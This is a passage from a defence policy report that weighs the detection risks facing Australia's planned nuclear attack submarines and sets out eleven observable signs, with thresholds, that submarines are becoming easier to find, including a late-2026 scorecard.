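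*Undersea power* (2026), a paper from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, adds that a diesel boat has to do this a dozen or more times between Perth and Darwin. Suppose it does so 12 times, for an hour each time. If a surveillance satellite passes every 12 hours, the chance that at least one pass falls within one of those hours is 65 per cent. If one passes every three hours, the chance is 99 per cent. The satellite would still have to recognise a small mast among the waves, and a captain who knows the orbits can choose the timing. Even so, an SSN avoids most of this risk.

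But this only shows that SSNs are better than diesel submarines. The Department of Defence (2023) also made a relative claim, telling ministers that SSNs could work in contested areas with "a lower risk of detection". Neither argument shows that buying SSNs is better than spending the money on aircraft, missiles and drones.

ASPI's other arguments are uneven. It points out that Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 vanished in the southern Indian Ocean although nobody had designed the aircraft to be hard to find. This shows how big the ocean is, but a silent wreck on the deep seabed is a different target from a submarine moving through a network of sensors. ASPI's argument that sensors would be early targets in a war is more persuasive. An SSBN gains little from this if a surprise attack comes on the first day, but an SSN can wait until its own side has destroyed part of the network.

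Official assurances about Australia's submarines have a poor record. Hellyer recounts that at a Senate hearing in March 2021, Senator Malcolm Roberts asked whether the diesel submarines Australia had ordered from France would be obsolete before they were ready. Officials said they would not, and six months later the government cancelled the order. In October 2021 the navy's chief, Vice Admiral Mike Noonan, told a Senate committee that the ageing Collins boats would face "greater risk of detection", according to Government Career's *Collins Class could linger*. Australian officials have therefore changed their public assessment of diesel boats, but not of SSNs.

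Current reviews give little attention to whether the submarines can stay hidden. The AUKUS Public Inquiry (2026), which campaigners, former politicians and retired officers set up in June, lists six questions that an inquiry must answer. They cover delivery, nuclear waste, jobs, war with China, sovereignty and safety, but not detection.

### How attack submarines differ from SSBNs

An SSBN can choose the quietest part of a huge patrol area and move slowly, but an SSN has to go where its targets are, often in shallow or defended water, and sometimes has to hurry. A Virginia can exceed 25 knots, according to Breaking Defense. At 25 knots it makes more noise and puts about 25 times as much energy into each metre of its wake as it does at 5 knots. An SSN gathering intelligence also has to raise a mast to intercept radio signals or send reports.

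Size and speed also give the SSN some advantages. A Virginia displaces less than half as much water as an Ohio-class SSBN. If its magnetism is smaller in the same proportion, a magnetic detector's range against it is about a quarter shorter. A Virginia can also outrun most underwater drones. The American Remus 600, for example, has a top speed of 5 knots, according to Breaking Defense.

The two kinds of submarine also need different degrees of safety, because an SSBN force can retaliate if only one boat survives, while an SSN has to survive one mission after another. The table applies the same risk to both and assumes that losses are independent.

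| Chance of losing a boat | Chance of losing all of ten SSBNs | Missions an SSN completes, on average, before its loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | one in 10 billion | 9 |
| 50% | one in 1,000 | 1 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.1 |

Sensors that found half of all submarines would therefore leave a ten-boat deterrent almost intact but make SSN missions extremely dangerous. The weak form of transparency matters much more to Australia than to the American SSBN force. An opponent may also defeat an SSN just by driving it away.

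On the other hand, the loss of one SSN would not expose Australia to a disarming nuclear strike. The government can also keep its boats out of dangerous water, whereas a country that relies on continuous SSBN patrols must keep sending them out. But with three Virginias, Australia might have only one at sea much of the time, and if one were sunk, it would lose a third of its fleet and more than 100 people.

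### A mission near the Chinese coast

Suppose an Australian SSN spends ten days watching a Chinese naval base from shallow water, in an area 200 kilometres square. A passive sensor would detect a slow American-built boat from about 180 metres away, according to public noise estimates. But China could use active sonar close to its own shore, and Stefanick's figures for the Yellow Sea suggest a detection range of 3.5 to 5 kilometres.

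Covering the whole area would take at least 500 to 1,000 active sonars. China could manage with far fewer, because the submarine has to keep moving. With 50 sonars scattered at random, a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour would come within range of one every 8 to 11 hours, or 20 to 30 times during the mission. The crew could hear the pulses and steer away, but would not know where any silent receivers were. Even if the submarine avoided nine encounters in ten, two or three would remain.

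China could follow up a contact quickly because its aircraft are close. An hour after contact, a boat escaping at 5 knots could be anywhere within 270 square kilometres. At 20 knots the area would grow to 4,300 square kilometres, but the extra noise would make the boat easier for passive sensors to detect. China would still have to tell the SSN from fishing boats, wrecks and its own submarines. But it would need to succeed against only one boat rather than a whole fleet at once.

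A newer kind of sensor could further reduce the number needed. The Guardian reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University developed a seabed sensor that detects faint electromagnetic waves from a turning propeller nearly 20 kilometres away. At that range, 32 sensors could in theory cover the area. The newspaper does not give the target's speed, the false-alarm rate or the test conditions, so the range may not apply to a quiet submarine in a busy sea.

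No public evidence shows how many active sonars China has in such waters or how often they detect a quiet submarine. But the number needed is small enough that Australia should plan for this mission to become very dangerous, possibly before the 2040s. The journey adds some risk too. A boat from Perth would normally pass between the Indonesian islands, for example through the Lombok Strait, which is about 20 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Two sensors with a range of 5 kilometres could cover it, though China would have to plant them secretly in Indonesian waters.

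### A mission in the Indian Ocean

The Lowy Institute's *Deterring at a distance* lists countering a blockade and deterring attacks from long range among the fleet's purposes. Both could involve following Chinese warships far from China, such as the group that sailed around Australia in 2025. The base near Perth opens directly onto the Indian Ocean, so an SSN would not have to pass through a foreign strait.

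If the SSN moves fast enough to be 20 dB louder than on a slow patrol, a passive sensor could detect it from about 1.8 kilometres away instead of 180 metres. Covering 10 million square kilometres would still take about a million sensors, many of them hanging in deep water. If processing cut that number by a factor of 15, the most favourable case considered earlier, about 67,000 would be needed.

The warships' own sonar is a more realistic danger. With active sonar they might detect the SSN from about 18 kilometres, as in the earlier example, but its crew would hear the pulses from much further away. Surface ships are also loud, so an SSN could often follow them from outside their detection range. Attacking would reveal roughly where the SSN was, but six hours later, at 20 knots, it could be anywhere within an area of 155,000 square kilometres, and land-based Chinese aircraft would probably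 be thousands of kilometres away.

A Chinese SSN waiting outside Perth could avoid the search by trailing the Australian boat from port. But the Chinese submarine would have to stay hidden far from home, near a coast where Australia and the United States can patrol. This mission therefore looks much safer than the one near China, and probably will for at least the next 20 years.

### What an Australian decision-maker could conclude

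The case for the Virginias differs from the case for the boats Australia will build later. The table is based on the Virginias arriving in 2032, 2035 and 2038, the dates in the 2023 plan. According to Ciccone in *Senate Adjournment*, the agency expects each to have more than 20 years of service left, so the table uses 20. For the later boats, it uses one delivery from Adelaide every three years from 2042 to 2063, and 30 years of service for each.

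| Year in which submarines can no longer hide | Virginia service completed by then | Australian-built service completed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 75% | 6% |
| 2055 | 95% | 15% |
| 2060 | 100% | 26% |

Even if the ANU forecast were entirely right, Australia would have little reason to refuse the Virginias, which would serve mostly before the 2050s. American shipyards are a more immediate risk. In an interview published by the Royal Australian Navy (2026), Hammond said the US Navy expected to reach two Virginias a year by 2030, below the ideal rate of 2.33. The American president must also certify that each sale will not weaken the US Navy's undersea capabilities.

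The forecast matters much more for the Australian-built boats. Building them faster, as Bradbury and his colleagues recommend, would not help much. If every boat arrived three years earlier, the share of their service completed by 2055 would rise only from 15 to 21 per cent. The forecast is a better argument for limiting the number of later boats than for building them faster.

Australia does not have to order all eight boats now. Hammond expects governments to recommit to the programme after each election, and the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Agreement* puts the start of construction in the late 2020s. But waiting can't save all the money, because the shipyard has to come first. The government has made a A$3.9 billion down payment on a yard that may eventually cost A$30 billion. It could sensibly decide on the last few boats separately, after reviewing the evidence on detection.

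The choice also depends on what Australia wants the boats to do. The risk of detection is already a serious objection if their main purpose is to join American operations near China's coast, but it is much smaller if they are meant to protect sea lanes and threaten warships far from China. Australia could leave the most dangerous coastal tasks to drones, as Hammond suggests. It has committed A$1.7 billion to dozens of Ghost Shark underwater drones, which Marles describes as a complement to the submarines. Drones are limited in speed and endurance, but losing one would be far less serious than losing an SSN and its crew.

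## Choosing signs that submarines are becoming detectable

People without a security clearance cannot test a navy's sonar, but they can watch for changes that a real advance in detection would probably cause. Brixey-Williams (2020) identifies five trends in *Prospects for Game-Changers in Detection Technology*: more platforms carrying sensors, better signal processing, more continuous observation, sharper sensors and faster data links. All five could continue for decades without exposing a single SSBN. A useful sign therefore needs a threshold that would be hard to reach unless submarines were becoming easier to find.

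### Eleven signs and who would notice them

| Sign | Who could see it | How early | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful sea trial against a quiet, deep, slow submarine | Engineers and journalists, if the navy publishes | Years ahead | An easy or staged test |
| Thousands of sensors in a rival's patrol area | Ship trackers, fishing crews, reporters with purchase records | Weeks to a year ahead | Ocean science, cable protection |
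| Cheap, quiet drones with long endurance and good data links | Trade press, civilian buyers | Years ahead | Offshore industry, seabed mapping |
| SSBNs withdraw to bastions | Foreign navies, satellite analysts | Late | Longer-range missiles |
| Protection continues after SSBNs dive | Foreign navies, budget analysts | Late | Fear of sabotage |
| Patrols become much longer or shorter | Nuclear-force researchers, local press | Late | Maintenance, crew shortages |
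| SSBNs routinely use decoys | Contractors, budget analysts | Late | Caution about a weak threat |
| More encounters at sea | Governments, press | Uncertain | More boats at sea, more openness |
| Warheads or money move off submarines | Arms-control researchers, legislators | Late | Treaties, shipyard delays |
| Officials stop calling SSBNs survivable | Anyone | Late | A campaign for another weapon |
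| Governments propose limits on hunting SSBNs | Anyone | Uncertain | Fear of accidental escalation |

The first three signs come from the side that hunts submarines, so they can appear before any boat is in danger. Most of the others come from the side that owns the boats, and appear only after it learns or suspects that its boats can be detected. The Soviet Navy, for instance, seems to have learned how well the Americans were tracking its submarines only years after the tracking began.

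### Thresholds for the technical signs

**Sea trials.** The target should be a nuclear submarine, or a substitute with a source level of 110 dB or less, moving at 5 knots or slower and at least 100 metres down in the open ocean. The sensor should detect it from 10 kilometres away, the range at which 32,000 sensors could cover 10 million square kilometres. In the earlier example, a few aircraft could check the 46 false alarms a day that remained from a network of that size, or about one per sensor every 700 days.

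A convincing trial would have to be long. To be 95 per cent confident that a sensor averages no more than one false alarm every 700 days, testers would need about 2,100 sensor-days without one, such as 100 sensors running for three weeks. If false alarms occurred at random at that rate, the chance of none in 2,100 days would be exp(−3), or 5 per cent. To show with the same confidence that a sensor detects at least 90 per cent of passing submarines, they would need 29 passes in a row without a miss. Li and colleagues' simulation had no false alarms in 288 two-minute recordings, or 0.4 sensor-days, which rules out only rates above about seven a day.

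**Sensor fields.** A reasonable threshold is 2,000 acoustic sensors in a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres. This assumes that one sensor can detect a submarine from 10 kilometres, and it allows for the most favourable processing gain considered earlier, a factor of 15. In a sea the size of the Sea of Okhotsk, the threshold falls to about 340. Sensors count only if they are where a rival's SSBNs patrol, because a dense field near its owner's coast mostly protects the owner's boats.

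Maintenance could make a large sensor field conspicuous. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Why the Pioneer Moorings Are Turned Every Six Months* explains that crews replace one group of scientific moorings twice a year, largely because algae and barnacles grow on them. At that rate, 2,000 sensors would need 11 replacements a day. If a ship could replace two a day, six ships would have to work all year. Sensors in deep, dark water should last longer. With the five-year life assumed earlier, 2,000 sensors would need about 400 replacements a year, which one ship could handle in 200 days.

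A sensor field that lasts for years would be strong evidence of permanent tracking, but a surprise attack needs sensors for only a few weeks. A navy laying 100 sensors a day could lay 2,000 in 20 days. The sudden appearance of such a field should therefore cause alarm even if nobody maintains it.

**Power and data links.** To follow an SSBN through an average American patrol, a drone would have to run for 77 days at 5 knots, about six times as long as in the Chinese calculation given earlier. It would also have to be quiet and much cheaper than an attack submarine. Without these last two conditions, Russia's nuclear-powered Poseidon would probably qualify, though it is a weapon and not a quiet pursuer. O'Connor reports that President Putin said in July 2026 that work on Poseidon had reached its "final stage".

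Depth records are a poor guide too. Horowitz describes a Chinese prototype that can dive to 6,000 metres, which is useful on the seabed but unnecessary for following an SSBN a few hundred metres down.

The threshold for data transmission is a million bits a second over 18 kilometres without a cable. Neighbouring sensors in a 32,000-sensor network could then share raw recordings, but this rate is 200 times the acoustic rate used earlier. Acoustic links may never reach it, because the high frequencies that carry more data fade faster. Baker calls real-time transmission in deep water a distant aspiration and suggests underwater stations where drones could recharge and unload data. Hundreds of such stations far from their owner's coast would be a more realistic sign.

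### Thresholds for changes in behaviour and policy

Russia and China already use bastions, so a move into bastions would be informative only if the United States, Britain or France made it. The threshold is one of these three keeping most of its patrols near home for a year. Even then, the reason could be longer-range missiles, such as those that let Chinese boats threaten much of the United States from home waters. A Chinese boat leaving its bastion would not prove that China thought the boat was safe, because China might want to fire from other directions, which Stefanick notes could complicate American missile defence.

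Escorts near a port are weak evidence that submarines are becoming detectable, because American SSBNs already sail with guard vessels until they reach a safe place to dive. Peck (2026), in *US Navy fears ballistic missile subs can be hit by drones*, reports that the US Navy is looking for better ways to protect the boats and their bases from drones and anti-tank rockets, so an increase in surface escorts could have nothing to do with sonar. Protection should count as a sign only if it is a standing practice and continues after the boat has dived.

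Patrol lengths can change for reasons unrelated to detectability. British patrols, for example, have more than doubled in length since the 1970s because of delays in maintaining the other boats. For the United States, a reasonable threshold for concern is an average patrol about a quarter shorter or longer than today's 77 days (below 58 or above 96) for three years without a maintenance problem. The number of patrols is a worse measure, because it will fall if the fleet shrinks while Columbia-class boats replace the Ohio class.

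A navy may also buy decoys out of caution, even when the threat is weak. Clark (2023), in *The US submarine force should be silent no more*, urges the Navy to use jammers and decoys, but for attack submarines near China and Russia. He notes that American air forces in Vietnam diverted about a third of their strike packages to countering air defences, although the main missile was only about 2 per cent effective. Decoys therefore count as a sign here only if a Western navy buys them for routine SSBN patrols in the open ocean.

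A good threshold for improved detection is proof that a rival followed at least two SSBNs in deep water, far from port, within a year. Collisions should not count, because the 2009 collision between British and French SSBNs and the 1992 collision between Russian and American attack submarines off Murmansk are easier to explain if the crews could not hear each other well.

The warhead threshold is met if submarines' share of warheads falls by ten percentage points within five years and no treaty explains the fall. The threshold for official wording is met if an American review identifies a credible near-term threat to SSBNs or no longer calls them the most survivable force.

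A formal proposal by a nuclear-armed government to limit strategic anti-submarine warfare would also be a sign, but an ambiguous one, because a government could have reason to want limits even if most hunts for SSBNs failed. Stefanick quotes an analysis by David Logan suggesting that the United States might limit operations against Chinese SSBNs. Logan worries that a hunt for Chinese attack submarines could accidentally threaten SSBNs and cause nuclear escalation.

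### Why the United States removed ocean sensors in 2026

In 2026 the US government began dismantling a large network of ocean sensors. The evidence does not support treating this as an attempt to hide data that help find submarines, or as proof that the government no longer thought such sensors useful.

The network, the Ocean Observatories Initiative, is funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF) and uses moorings, gliders and seabed instruments to study the climate, marine life and coastal flooding. According to Kaufman's *Trump Administration Backtracks On Removing Ocean Sensors* (2026), it cost $386 million, entered full operation in 2016 and was meant to run for at least 25 years. The NSF proposed cutting the network's funding by 80 per cent for 2026, but Congress refused. In May the agency announced that it would remove nearly all the equipment in the water, saying it wanted its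 spending to match changing scientific priorities and new technologies. The Ocean Observatories Initiative's *NSF OOI Descoping Update for the Community* (2026) called this a "major descoping".

Just Security's *Going Dark* put the loss at more than 900 instruments and argued that it would harm national security. The instruments measure temperature, salinity and the speed of sound, which determine sonar's range. But these data can help a navy hide its own submarines as well as find those of other navies, and the US military collects its own ocean data.

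The removal stopped within weeks. On 17 June the Senate passed a measure to halt it, and a day later NSF's *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* announced that no more equipment would be removed. Only the Endurance Array, off Oregon and Washington, had been taken out. *Ocean observatories go dark off Pacific Northwest coast* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the array's three floating stations off Washington had already left the water in September 2025. The Ocean Observatories Initiative's *NSF Advances Endurance Array Redeployment* (2026) scheduled gliders for the summer, several moorings for early October and full restoration for spring 2027. Its explanation for the gap, "planned maintenance and servicing", is an example of how little official wording can reveal about the reason for a decision.

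The network's long-term future is undecided. NSF's *Request for Input on Future Ocean Observing Priorities* invited public comment until 30 September on which observations the agency should fund. The episode is about research budgets, so it does not count for or against any of the 11 signs, whatever NSF decides.

The network gives a rough idea of what a submarine-detection field might cost. Dividing its $386 million cost by 900 instruments gives at most about $430,000 each, including moorings and cables, or about four times the price per sensor assumed earlier. At that price, 2,000 sensors would cost up to $860 million and 32,000 up to nearly $14 billion. Mass-produced acoustic sensors could be cheaper, but each might need many microphones.

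### The score in late 2026

| Sign | Threshold reached? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sea trial | No | Published tests lack a quiet submarine, a range or a false-alarm rate |
| Sensor field | No | Known networks are local or far too small |
| Power and data links | No | Large American drones are late; nobody outside China can confirm that its drones are operational |
| Move to bastions | No | American SSBNs still use the open ocean |
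| Protection after diving | Partly | Britain's Atlantic Bastion programme is partly meant to protect its SSBNs |
| Patrol length | No | Maintenance explains the British change |
| Decoys for SSBNs | Unclear | Navies publish little |
| Encounters | Unclear | Navies rarely report them |
| Warheads or money | No | Western governments are still paying for new SSBNs |
| Official wording | Unclear | The 2022 American review is too old to score 2026 |
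| Limits on hunting SSBNs | No | The known suggestion came from an analyst |

The number of sensors is the sign furthest from its threshold. A photograph caption in *From CONOPS to Kill Chains* (Strachan 2026) gives a US Navy goal of more than 50 gliders worldwide. These gliders gather data for ocean forecasts. Even if 50 gliders could each hear an SSBN from 10 kilometres away, they would cover less than 0.2 per cent of a 10-million-square-kilometre patrol area.

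China is preparing for underwater operations on a larger scale. Bruce Jones told O'Connor that it is carrying out huge seabed surveys in parts of the western Pacific that are rich in minerals but where the two navies might also fight. Satellite images show what analysts believe is a large new ship for launching and recovering underwater drones. The surveys and the ship are worth following, although neither shows that China has installed a field of sensors.

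### False positives and breakthroughs without signs

With 11 signs to watch, some will probably reach their thresholds by chance. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so in a given year for reasons unrelated to detection. If the signs are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69 per cent, but the chance of three or more is only 9 per cent. If a real breakthrough raised each sign's chance to 30 per cent, the chance of three or more would be 69 per cent.

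Some breakthroughs might produce no extra signs. Better software could run on arrays a navy already owns, and a spy could supply patrol orders without any new sensor. The submarines' owner would not know about either, so it would have no reason to change its patrols or its budget. Sanchez expects only one technology, AI applied to passive sonar, to improve detection, and it is also one of the easiest to hide.

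The table starts from the earlier estimate of a 2 per cent chance that a navy can already find most American SSBNs. In the last column, half of all possible breakthroughs leave each sign's chance of appearing at its usual 10 per cent.

| Signs that reach their thresholds in a year | Estimate if every breakthrough makes signs likelier | Estimate if half do not |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 14% | 8% |
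| None | 0.1% | 1.1% |

A year without signs is therefore much less reassuring if breakthroughs can be hidden. The signs are also not independent. A war scare could lead a navy to add escorts, buy decoys and change its patrols at once, so three signs of different kinds should count for more than three changes in one navy's operations.

The risk of a hidden breakthrough is greatest for Britain, and for France when it has only one boat at sea. A rival could follow a lone boat with one attack submarine without producing any of the 11 signs. Following ten American boats might take 30 attack submarines, and satellite images could reveal that unusually many were missing from port, though not where they had gone.
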